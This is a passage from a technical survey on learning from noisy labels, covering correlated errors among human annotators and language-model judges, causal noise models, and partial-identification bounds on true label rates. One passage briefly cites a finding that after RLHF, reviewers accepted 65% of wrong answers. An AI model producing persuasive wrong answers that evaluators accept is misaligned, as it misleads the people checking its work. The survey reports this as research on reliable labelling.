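These labels satisfy Kruskal's condition with the cue, rather than the true label, as the hidden variable. The model therefore recovers the cue in place of the true label and estimates each annotator's accuracy as 95%. Their real accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%.

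A majority vote of the three annotators matches the cue on 99.3% of inputs and the truth on 59.9%. Adding annotators brings the vote closer to the cue, so its accuracy approaches a limit of 60%. If annotators with the same 59% accuracy made independent errors, a majority of three would be right 63.4% of the time, and the majority of a large enough panel would almost always be right.

The labels don't reveal the problem, because three very accurate annotators would produce exactly the same ones. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and language models, allows for both explanations by tracking the probability that a label is correct alongside the probability that the judges share a bias. In this example, verified labels would be needed to distinguish the two explanations, and a hundred would be enough because 59 correct out of 100 is far from 95.

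Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version for language models used as yes-or-no labellers. If the models' errors may depend on each other in any way given the truth, the labels are consistent with any share of inputs being truly positive, from 0 to 1, however many models and prompts the learner uses. The proof gives positives and negatives the same distribution of label patterns, the one observed in the data. The range stays the same if positives must receive at least as many positive labels as negatives, because equal numbers meet that requirement. Measurements of accuracy from outside the data do narrow the range.

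The three-label argument fails when the labels are dependent given the true label, even if flip rates are constant. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, study images that carry several tags at once and use the noisy tags for other classes as extra observations. The noisy tags for "sea", "blue" and "dolphin" identify the flip rates for "sea" if the "blue" and "dolphin" tags are independent given whether the sea is present. They prove that three tags are not enough without this independence.

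*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for dependence between diagnostic tests. Tests may measure the same biomarker, which corresponds to a shared cue, or they may all be more sensitive to severe disease, which corresponds to varying difficulty. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that, for the kinds of dependence it simulated, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates of accuracy but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard. In the cue example, however, treating any one annotator as the gold standard would give about the same answers as the model.

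### Crowds with occasional outliers

Several annotators can help when only a few inputs have unusual error rates. In *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024) assume that each annotator's error rates are constant on most inputs and depend on the input only for occasional outliers. They show that labels from one annotator are not enough to detect the outliers or identify the classifier that clean labels would give, but that several annotators make both possible under certain conditions.

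Their method relies on ordinary inputs occupying a low-dimensional subspace. For example, suppose one reviewer accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and another accepts 80% and 20%. As η(x) goes from 0 to 1, their acceptance rates move along a straight line from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.8). An input with rates of (0.9, 0.2) is far from this line, so it must be an outlier. The first reviewer's rate alone would not reveal this, because every rate from 0.4 to 0.9 fits some η(x).

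This geometry reveals inputs that affect annotators differently. But a wrong answer that both reviewers accept as often as a correct one would have rates of (0.9, 0.8), at the end of the line, and would be mistaken for an ordinary correct answer.

### Neighbours and features as extra labellers

When each input has only one label, a learner can try to use the labels of similar inputs as well. Liu and colleagues describe the assumption behind this, 2-NN clusterability, under which an input and its two nearest neighbours have the same true class. If the three inputs also have the same flip rates and independent errors, their labels work like three labels for one input. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 99% of inputs satisfied 2-NN clusterability when similarity was measured with a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% did with a network trained on noisy labels.

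Similarity in features predicts the class of a photograph better than it predicts whether an argument is correct. A valid proof and a copy with one false line are similar by most measures, but only the first is correct.

Each group of three neighbours usually has one settled class, so the learner has to count patterns of agreement over many groups and assume that they share a transition matrix. If it wrongly combines two populations with different matrices, no single estimate can be close to both. By the triangle inequality, its distances from the two matrices add up to at least the distance between them. (Liu and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound.)

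An input's features can also take the place of labellers. Liu and colleagues prove that, within a group of inputs that share T(x), one informative label per input is enough if each input has at least K features that are independent given the true class. Each feature must also have a Kruskal rank of at least 2, so that it distinguishes every pair of classes. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 40% simulated noise, the average error per entry of the estimated matrix was 8.4 percentage points with features from a network trained on noisy labels, and 2.5 points with features from a network trained, without labels, to separate independent factors. As in the simulations in the previous section, the flip rates did not depend on the image.

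Nguyen, Do and Carneiro average an input's label with those of similar inputs to estimate its noisy label distribution, then have a computer draw 2C − 1 or more labels from that estimate. They say that this meets their identifiability condition without further heuristics. But in the version they adopt to save computation, the estimate is a single list of label probabilities and the draws from it are independent. If the estimated probability of a positive label is 70%, three simulated labels are all positive 34.3% of the time, whatever share of the answers is actually correct. Real reviewers' labels for one answer all depend on whether it is correct, so they agree more often than independent draws would. The simulated labels lack this excess agreement. The theorem therefore does not explain the method's competitive performance on benchmarks.

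### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models are a cheap source of repeated labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests treating each language model as an annotator in the Dawid–Skene model or GLAD. Whether this works depends on how independent the language models' errors are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. When one model graded the others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than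 itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Later studies convert the correlation into a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the variance of their average error equals that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. However many judges the panel has, this number cannot exceed 1/r. For the three annotators who share a cue, r is 0.80, and they amount to 1.15 effective votes.

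Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Their main panel was five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and they also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

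| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier models were each 91–93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies reduces the correlation only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of automatic judge.

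In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation with independent errors, its accuracy was about 94%. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%, even with access to the reference labels.

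Some of this correlation could come from items that are hard for every judge. Letting accuracy vary with human disagreement in Kohli's simulation explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find hard, and on ambiguous items a shared "error" may be a defensible minority reading. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the open-weight models' errors instead, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between frontier models. Neither study identifies the cause. The cause makes little difference for the three-label theorem, since varying difficulty and shared bias both violate independence in pooled data.

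Ignoring the correlation can reverse a decision. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time and call an answer correct, while a third is right 80% of the time and calls it wrong. If their errors are independent and the answer was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, the odds that it is correct are (7/3)² × (1/4), or about 1.4 to 1. If one of the two agreeing judges copies the other, the odds are (7/3) × (1/4), or about 0.6 to 1. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a three-judge example with weaker dependence in which assuming independence also yields the wrong label, even though the method uses each judge's true accuracy.

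Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the panel's average correlation can fall while its majority vote becomes less reliable. The number of effective votes does not predict accuracy either. Adding the five open-weight models, with one prompt each, to six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together reached 93.3% on the same items with only 1.4 effective votes.

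Independence matters more than accuracy for identifying flip rates, because a label only has to be informative. Frontier and open-weight models are promising as two nearly independent sources, since their errors have a correlation of 0.07. The theorem needs three sources, and judges within each group are too strongly correlated to provide the third. Human labellers might provide it, if they are not misled by the same input features as the models.

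## Using the causal relation between inputs and labels

The inputs themselves can sometimes make up for having only one label each. Whether they do depends partly on how the data arose. In photographs of house numbers, the number came first and then shaped the picture, so the true label is a cause of the input. The distribution of inputs is then a mixture with one component for each class:

P(X) = Σᵢ P(Y = i) P(X | Y = i).

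If the components have a recognisable shape, a learner can separate them without any labels. In other data, the true label is a function of the input or a judgement about it, and the distribution of inputs may reveal nothing about the rule. For example, knowing which numbers appear most often in a list doesn't help to work out which are prime. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues made this argument in a 2012 paper on causal and anticausal learning.

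### Finding two clusters and naming them

Suppose two classes are equally common. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −2 for one class and at 2 for the other. Only one pair of normal distributions can produce this mixture, so with enough unlabelled inputs the learner finds both. The probability that an input x belongs to the class centred at 2 is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), which is 0.88 at x = 0.5.

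It is still unclear which class is positive, so η(0.5) is either 0.88 or 0.12. The noisy labels are needed only to choose between these two values. If 70% of the labels to the right of zero are positive and 20% of those to the left are, the learner takes the right-hand class as positive. A few dozen labels are enough to detect such a difference, and the flip rates can vary within each cluster.

The learner gives the classes the wrong names if too many labels are wrong. Suppose the right-hand class is positive. To the right of zero, labellers mark 60% of true positives as negative and 10% of true negatives as positive. To the left, they mark 60% of true negatives as positive and 10% of true positives as negative. Then 39% of the labels on the right and 61% of those on the left are positive, so the learner swaps the names and puts η(0.5) at 0.12. The flip rates sum to 0.7 at every input, so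 the usual assumption that they sum to less than 1 holds but does not prevent the swap.

If labellers had instead marked only 10% of the true negatives on the left as positive, 12% of the labels there would be positive. Comparing the share of positive labels on each side would name both clusters correctly, even though most labels on the right are wrong. But a learner that named each cluster by its majority label would call both negative.

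*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) treats identifying everything except the names of the hidden classes as sufficient for most applications. In classification, however, swapping the two names reverses every prediction. One verified label at x = 3 would show which name belongs to which class, with about a six-in-a-million chance of error.

Even with the right names, the flip rates are not identifiable. If η(0.5) = 0.88 and η̃(0.5) = 0.7, then ρ₊ can be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.30 and ρ₋ anywhere from 0 to 0.70. The learner doesn't need the flip rates, because it already has the clean posterior.

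This example depends on each class having a normal distribution. Knowing only that the class causes the input would not be enough. If the classes could have any distribution, the positive class could instead consist of all inputs more than two units from zero, which also make up half of the inputs.

### A structural causal model of noisy labels

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning under Structural Causal Models*, apply this idea to images with a method called CausalNL. A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its causes and some independent randomness. Here the true label Y and a hidden variable Z cause the image X, and X and Y together cause the noisy label Ỹ. For a house number, Y is the digit, and Z covers such things as lighting, camera angle and font. The joint distribution is

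P(X, Ỹ, Y, Z) = P(Y) P(Z) P(X | Y, Z) P(Ỹ | Y, X).

The arrows alone do not restrict the clean posterior. Summing over Z leaves P(Y) P(X | Y) P(Ỹ | Y, X), and by the chain rule any joint distribution of X, Y and Ỹ has this form. Any restriction has to come from limits on P(X | Y, Z), which Yao and colleagues impose by giving Z far fewer dimensions than the image.

They train four networks together:

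1. An encoder predicts Y from the image.
2. A second encoder predicts Z from the image and Y.
3. A decoder reconstructs the image from Y and Z.
4. A second decoder predicts the noisy label from the image and Y.

The exact probability of the data is too hard to compute, so the networks maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, a technique known as variational inference. For one image and label, the bound is

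E[log p(x | y, z)] + E[log p(ỹ | y, x)] − KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y)) − E[KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z))],

where q stands for the encoders' predictions and the averages are over those predictions. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards accurate prediction of the noisy label. The last two, which are Kullback–Leibler divergences, keep Y close to a uniform distribution and Z close to a standard normal one.

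Because Z is small, the decoder should need Y to reconstruct the image well, so Y should come to represent a cluster of similar images. To match clusters to classes, the method uses co-teaching, in which two copies of the model each select low-loss examples to train the other. It treats the noisy labels of those examples as reliable.

Yao and colleagues say that modelling the images "encourages" identifiability, but they leave a proof to future work. In their two-dimensional demonstration, each class is a curved band of points and Z has one dimension. With 45% label noise, the method recovered the classes and co-teaching alone did not. The assumption fits this dataset well but is harder to justify for photographs. In the tests with simulated noise, Z has 25 dimensions, while Y only picks one of ten or a hundred classes. Y might improve reconstruction most by encoding whether the background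 is light or dark, rather than the class.

Y might also end up carrying no information, a problem called posterior collapse. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) describes work linking this problem to a lack of identifiability. It also cites work that proves identifiability for broad classes of variational models, but only under further assumptions.

### Splitting the input into two parts

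In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) treat the input as a cause of the label, rather than the reverse. They divide the input into a noise-resistant part X₁, which determines the true label, and a noise-sensitive part X₂, which influences labelling errors. A hidden variable Z, such as shadow or an annotator's carelessness, can affect X₂, the noisy label or both.

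Their target is the "causal transition matrix", P(Ỹ | do(Y), X). The notation do(Y) means setting the true label to a given value by intervention, instead of observing it. They prove that this matrix is identifiable if the learner recovers X₂. Once Y and X₂ are fixed, X₁ has no further influence on the noisy label, and intervening on Y has the same effect as observing it, so

P(Ỹ | do(Y), X) = P(Ỹ | Y, X₂).

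This identifiability is weaker than the learner needs, because the right-hand side still contains Y, which the learner does not observe. If X₂ were the whole input, the right-hand side would be the original T(x), and every explanation of the 70% acceptance rate would remain possible. The theorem shows how to calculate the effect of an intervention from the joint distribution of Ỹ, Y and X₂, but doesn't show that noisy data determine that distribution.

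To fill this gap, Li and colleagues use co-teaching to find examples with a low loss and treat their noisy labels as true. They acknowledge that this may work poorly when the noise rate is high. Systematic errors are a problem even when the overall rate is low. Suppose reviewers accept 65% of a group of persuasive wrong answers, and a network has learned to predict that rate. Its loss is −log 0.65 = 0.43 on the answers labelled correct and −log 0.35 = 1.05 on those labelled wrong. Selecting the low-loss examples therefore keeps the answers that reviewers mistakenly accepted and discards those they rightly rejected.

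Nothing guarantees that training recovers X₂ either. The method rewards X₂ for helping to predict the noisy label, but features of the true class also help predict it. The method penalises X₁ for predicting the noisy label, although in its causal graph X₁ determines Y and Y influences Ỹ. If 80% of labels are right, any part of the image that reveals the true class also predicts the noisy label 80% of the time.

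### Results of the two methods

The table gives percentage accuracy on true test labels. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs. The percentages in the first column are rates of simulated noise, generated with Xia and colleagues' recipe, in which an example's flip rate doesn't depend on the image. The column headed "Without X₂" gives results for Li and colleagues' method with a transition that ignores the input, as under class-conditional noise.

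| Data | Co-teaching | CausalNL | Without X₂ | Full causal transition matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 20% | 93.93 | 94.06 | 93.86 | 94.13 |
| SVHN, 50% | 67.62 | 85.41 | 92.91 | 92.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 80.96 | 81.47 | 82.57 | 82.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 45.92 | 67.39 or 77.39 | 75.59 | 78.37 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 23.97 | 32.13 | 33.05 | 34.44 |
| Clothing1M | 60.15 | 72.24 or 68.90 | 70.48 | 72.25 |

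Two of the CausalNL results are in doubt. For CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, the preprint of *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) gives CausalNL's accuracy as 77.39%, while the final version gives 67.39% with the same standard deviation. Li and colleagues use the higher figure, so their method beats CausalNL by either 1 point or 11. For Clothing1M, they report 68.90% for CausalNL, but the original paper reports 72.24%, so their method is either 3.35 points better or about equal.

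Both methods help most when half the labels are wrong. On SVHN at that noise rate, most of the gain over co-teaching remains without X₂, so that part can't come from modelling how errors depend on the input. Yao and colleagues take CausalNL's higher accuracy as a sign that Y causes X in these datasets. That may well be true of photographs collected by class, but the extra networks could also improve accuracy by limiting overfitting.

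The gain from the causal transition matrix nearly disappears on human labels. Li and colleagues added the matrix to ProMix, which selects examples whose labels appear correct and expands that set during training. Accuracy rose from 96.02% to 96.16% on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N and from 73.62% to 73.66% on CIFAR-100N.

### Recent identifiability proofs

Ren (2026), in *MIND*, considers labels produced by other models, whose errors tend to occur on particular structures, such as surfaces without texture. Each input has a hidden error mode, and each mode has its own transition matrix. T(x) is the average of these matrices, weighted by the probability of each mode at x, much as in part-dependent noise. Ren claims that the matrices and weights are identifiable under three conditions:

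- Each mode has a region of feature space where it is certain.
- Each mode's matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning that every diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the others in its row.
- Each matrix has full rank.

These conditions are not sufficient, because they can make the error mode certain without making the true class certain. With only one mode, the noise is class-conditional. In the earlier example where η̃(x) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the noise-free matrix and the noisiest matrix that fits the data both meet all three conditions.

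Ren estimates the matrices by treating the classifier's predictions as the true labels. If the classifier has learned the annotator's mistakes, its predictions match the wrong labels and the estimated flip rates are too low.

In *Learning the Latent Causal Structure for Modeling Label Noise*, Lin, Yao and Liu (2024) start from transition matrices estimated at a few special inputs. They extend those estimates to other inputs by learning causal relations among hidden variables. The estimates at the special inputs still need a separate justification.

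Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study hidden-variable models in general. They prove that the hidden variables can be identified even when observations are not independent given those variables, provided the dependence is limited and the structure is sparse. They also prove an approximate result for cases where the exact conditions are not guaranteed. This could matter for labellers who share some of their errors, but the theorem is not about noisy labels.

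Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, prove that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the distribution of the hidden variables is unknown. They find that the resulting ambiguity is small and, with many observed variables, hinders estimation much less than people usually expect. With one noisy label per input, by contrast, explanations that fit the data equally well can differ as much as η(x) = 0 and η(x) = 1. An image's pixels supply many more observations, but they carry information about whatever shaped them, which may not be the class.

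### Semi-supervised learning or a noise model

Semi-supervised methods, such as DivideMix, learn from labelled and unlabelled examples together. Yao, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which is Better for Learning with Noisy Labels* that how well these methods perform depends heavily on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. If the features cause the label, semi-supervised methods should not help. Causal direction doesn't affect methods that model the noise, but these require transition probabilities that are known or identifiable, so they are not a reliable alternative when errors depend on the input.

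Results on photographs fit this argument. Li and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which DivideMix reaches 92.56% accuracy on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, while ordinary training reaches 77.69%. This isn't a clean test of causal direction, because DivideMix differs from ordinary training in several other ways.

Methods that assume a causal direction may do badly when that direction is wrong. *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation* (2023) makes this criticism of CausalNL and InstanceGM, which assume that the label causes the input, and of NPC and DyGEN, which assume the reverse. It also notes that NPC and DyGEN rely on a noisy classifier's confident predictions, which may be unreliable when the noise rate is high.

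In *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to infer from data with label errors whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. If the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs should contain no information about the noisy posterior, which need not hold if the label causes the input. They test for such information by injecting further noise, and report that the method works on a variety of datasets.

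### Labels that record whether something is correct

Whether a program passes its tests depends only on the program and the tests, and whether a proof is valid depends only on its text. In these cases the input causes the label, so clusters of similar inputs need not match the true classes.

Suppose the two clusters at −2 and 2 are now hesitant and confident answers, and half the answers in each cluster are correct. Reviewers accept 90% of correct confident answers and 70% of wrong ones, but only 30% of correct hesitant answers and 10% of wrong ones. A learner that assumes each class forms a cluster finds both clusters accurately, but it labels the confident one "correct" because reviewers accept 80% of confident answers overall and only 20% of hesitant ones. It estimates a clean posterior of 0.88 at x = 0.5 and nearly 1 at x = 3, although the true value is 0.5 at both points.

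A test of causal direction could also give the wrong result here. The clusters predict the reviewers' verdicts well, which suggests that the label causes the input, but they don't indicate whether the answers are correct.

Inputs can still carry some information about correctness when the two share a cause. For example, a writer who understands the question tends to answer correctly, and their understanding may also show in how they write. The most common answer to a numerical question is also often right, because correct answers agree while wrong answers can differ in many ways. Relying on the most common answer fails when many writers share a misconception, or when language models make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues found they often do.

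The label instead causes the input when someone decides in advance which items will be wrong, for example by inserting bugs into half of a set of working programs. The inputs are then a mixture of working and faulty programs, but the two groups may not form visible clusters if a bug changes only one character. The person who inserted the bugs already knows the true labels, and accidental bugs may look quite different.

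## Bounding the true label distribution and verifying a sample

If we cannot justify any condition that makes η(x) identifiable, we can still report every value of η(x) that fits the data and what we know about the errors. Economists call this partial identification, and the values that fit make up the identified set. With no restriction on the flip rates, the identified set usually runs from 0 to 1, but even a rough limit on how often reviewers make mistakes can shrink it considerably.

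### A cap on each flip rate

Suppose that neither flip rate at x exceeds a known cap ρ. At least a fraction 1 − ρ of the true positives keep their label, so η̃(x) ≥ (1 − ρ)η(x). At most a fraction ρ of the true negatives flip, so η̃(x) ≤ η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)). Solving both inequalities for η(x) gives

max(0, (η̃(x) − ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≤ η(x) ≤ min(1, η̃(x)/(1 − ρ)).

These bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible. This follows from the earlier construction, which reproduces η̃(x) by flipping labels in only one class. For a candidate η′ above η̃(x), the required flip rate is ρ₊(x) = 1 − η̃(x)/η′, which is within the cap exactly when η′ is at or below the upper bound. The same argument works for ρ₋(x) and the lower bound.

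If ρ = 0.2 and reviewers accept 70% of the answers with record x, then η(x) is between 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so "correct" is the more probable class. If they accept 55%, η(x) is between 0.4375 and 0.6875, so either class could be more probable. The table shows how the interval grows with the cap.

| Cap ρ | η(x) when η̃(x) = 0.7 | η(x) when η̃(x) = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.684 to 0.737 | 0.526 to 0.579 |
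| 0.1 | 0.667 to 0.778 | 0.500 to 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.438 to 0.688 |
| 0.3 | 0.571 to 1 | 0.357 to 0.786 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 to 1 | 0.100 to 1 |

The two classes can have different caps. The cap on ρ₋(x) sets the lower bound on η(x), and the cap on ρ₊(x) sets the upper bound. If reviewers reject at most 10% of correct answers and accept at most 40% of wrong ones, an acceptance rate of 70% means η(x) is between 0.5 and 0.778. If the cap on accepting wrong answers is raised to 65%, the rate found after RLHF in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the lower bound falls to 0.143.

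### Distilled examples

The lower bound is above one half when η̃(x) > (1 + ρ)/2, the threshold for the distilled examples described earlier. The upper bound is below one half when η̃(x) < (1 − ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.2, the bounds therefore determine the class of every input whose noisy posterior is above 0.6 or below 0.4.

*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduces distilled examples and uses both thresholds to build a training set from them. For each input that passes either threshold, the method replaces the noisy label with the class that the bounds imply. At η̃(x) = 0.7, every answer with the record gets the label "correct", including the 30% that reviewers rejected, although between 12.5% and 37.5% of all answers with the record are wrong.

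Cheng and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on distilled examples can converge to the Bayes classifier if the examples cover the same inputs as the original data. Selecting by threshold violates this condition because it leaves out every undecided input. They therefore obtain true labels for a random sample of the undecided inputs and weight the training examples to restore the original mix of inputs. If undecided inputs make up 30% of the data but only 1% of the training set, each undecided example gets a weight of about 30.

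They also assume that these true labels agree with the Bayes classifier, but the two can differ on ambiguous inputs. Where η(x) = 0.6, 40% of the true labels belong to the less probable class.

The table gives the average accuracy of logistic regression over 1,000 trials with simulated noise, at the highest caps tested (0.49 for the normal distributions and 0.5 for the other data). The learner had three verified labels in the first column and 20 in the others.

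| Training data | Two normal distributions | UCI image data | Handwritten sixes and eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 99.73 | 83.10 | 98.07 |
| Noisy labels | 88.57 | 68.72 | 77.73 |
| Noisy and verified labels | 88.74 | 69.19 | 78.06 |
| Distilled examples | 89.52 | 64.49 | 82.22 |
| Distilled examples and verified labels | 98.43 | 75.64 | 83.19 |

On the UCI images, training on distilled examples alone did worse than training on the noisy labels. Adding 20 verified labels, with the weighting, raised accuracy by 11 points on these images but by only one point on the digits.

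In these tests, the learner knew the caps. Cheng and colleagues also try to derive caps from the noisy labels. If the flip rates add up to less than 1, then ρ₋(x) ≤ η̃(x) and ρ₊(x) ≤ 1 − η̃(x). But these caps can never be used to determine a class, because η̃(x) would have to exceed (1 + η̃(x))/2, which is impossible for a probability. Cheng and colleagues therefore average the caps over an input's ten nearest neighbours, and report similar accuracy.

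The printed formulas for these averages have the two limits swapped. Where η̃(x) changes slowly, the printed version assigns a class whenever η̃(x) is above two thirds or below one third, which amounts to assuming a cap of one third. That was a reasonable guess in the simulations, where flip rates averaged about half the cap, but it did not come from the noisy labels. With the limits corrected, the method would assign a class to almost no inputs.

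### A cap on the overall error rate

A learner may know only that at most a share λ of all labels are wrong. Horowitz and Manski derive bounds for this situation and for a more favourable one in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), published in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. In both situations, the observed value equals the true value except in at most a share λ of cases, where any value may appear.

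In corrupted sampling, whether an error occurs can depend on the true value in any way, while in contaminated sampling it is unrelated to the true value. If the observed probability of an event is q, its true probability lies in the following intervals, cut off at 0 and 1.

| Model | Interval | With q = 0.7 and λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated sampling | (q − λ)/(1 − λ) to q/(1 − λ) | 0.625 to 0.875 |
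| Corrupted sampling | q − λ to q + λ | 0.5 to 0.9 |

The interval for corrupted sampling is wider because all the errors can fall in one class. For example, if reviewers accept all 500 correct answers and 200 of the 500 wrong ones, only 20% of the labels are wrong, but ρ₋ is 0.4. If only the overall error rate is capped at λ, η̃(x) must be more than λ from one half to determine the class, which is twice the distance required when each flip rate is capped at λ.

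The interval for contaminated sampling is the one derived above, with λ in place of ρ. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, report a proof by Francesca Molinari that contaminated sampling is equivalent to a cap on each class's error rate, and that corrupted sampling is equivalent to a cap on the overall error rate. The flip rates can differ between classes under contaminated sampling because an "error" may happen to match the truth more often in one class than in the other.

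Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, expresses any knowledge about the errors as restrictions on the transition matrix of misclassification probabilities. The identified set contains every distribution of true classes that some permitted matrix converts into the observed label distribution.

Manski and Molinari apply both kinds of cap to a 1990 survey of older men in the United States. The survey asked whether they needed help with daily activities and, if so, whether someone helped them bathe or shower. About 7.3% of the men reported needing this help. If at most 25% of the men in each true category answered either question wrongly, the true share is between 0 and 9.7%. If the 25% cap applies only to the men as a whole, the true share could reach 32.3%, because up to a quarter of the men might need help and deny it.

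The 25% cap was an informed guess. Reliability studies of similar questions in other populations implied upper limits of 17% and 36%. Raising the cap to 36% changes the two upper bounds to 11.4% and 43.3%, so the conclusion is much less sensitive to the size of the cap when the cap applies to each category.

Horowitz and Manski give an example in which the cap is easier to justify. The US Census Bureau, which fills in missing incomes with estimates, reported that 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000 in 1989. At most 12.1% of households had not been interviewed or had given incomplete answers. If any of the estimates could be wrong, the true share is between 39.4% and 63.6%. If whether a household answered is also unrelated to its income, the true share is between 44.8% and 58.6%. These intervals do not allow for households that misreport their income. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano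 (2011) combine bounds for missing incomes with bounds for misreported ones to study poverty rates.

### Further restrictions

Knowing which class has the higher error rate can narrow the bounds further. Suppose that ρ₊(x) ≤ ρ₋(x) ≤ 0.2, so reviewers misjudge wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. If they accept 45% of the answers, the cap alone puts η(x) between 0.3125 and 0.5625. The order of the flip rates lowers the upper bound to 0.45, which determines the class because most of the answers must then be wrong. Reviewers therefore mistakenly accept at least as many answers as they mistakenly reject. At an acceptance rate of 70%, the same ordering lowers the upper bound only from 0.875 to 0.833.

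*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) computes sharp bounds by optimisation, which can be easier than deriving a formula when there are several restrictions. For a single input, the unknowns are the four joint probabilities of the true and noisy labels. They add up to 1, and the two with a positive noisy label add up to η̃(x). The cap on ρ₊(x) is also a linear restriction, because it limits the probability of a rejected correct answer to ρ times the probability of a correct answer. A computer can then find the smallest and largest η(x) that satisfy all the restrictions.

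Bounds that are sharp at each input may still be too wide for several inputs together. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, uses the term outer region for a set that contains the identified set and also some impossible values. Suppose two records are equally common, reviewers accept 70% of the answers with each, and at most 10% of all labels are wrong. All the errors could be on one record, so η(x) can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 at either record. But η(x) can't be 0.9 at both, because 20% of all labels would then be wrong. The average of η(x) over the two records must be between 0.6 and 0.8.

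### Bounds for predictors and sampling error

Bounds on η(x) also limit a classifier's true error rate. With ρ = 0.2, predicting "correct" where η̃(x) = 0.7 is wrong between 12.5% and 37.5% of the time. Averaging these limits over all inputs gives bounds on the overall error rate, though these bounds can be wide.

Comparing two classifiers can be much more precise, because only the inputs on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on a tenth of all inputs, and η̃(x) is 0.7 on all of them. The classifier that predicts "correct" on those inputs has an error rate 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points lower than the other, even if the bounds on their error rates overlap.

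Where the class is undecided, a learner can choose the prediction with the smaller worst-case loss. At η̃(x) = 0.55 and ρ = 0.2, predicting "correct" adds at most 12.5 percentage points to the lowest possible error rate at that input, while predicting "wrong" adds up to 37.5. When both flip rates have the same cap, the safer prediction is always the more common noisy label, so ordinary training has the right target. This is consistent with Im and Grigas's conclusion that ordinary training is optimal up to a constant factor.

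The safer prediction can differ from the more common label when the caps are unequal. With caps of 0.1 on ρ₊(x) and 0.4 on ρ₋(x), the safer prediction is "correct" only when the acceptance rate is above 60%. At 55%, it is therefore "wrong", even though most reviewers accept.

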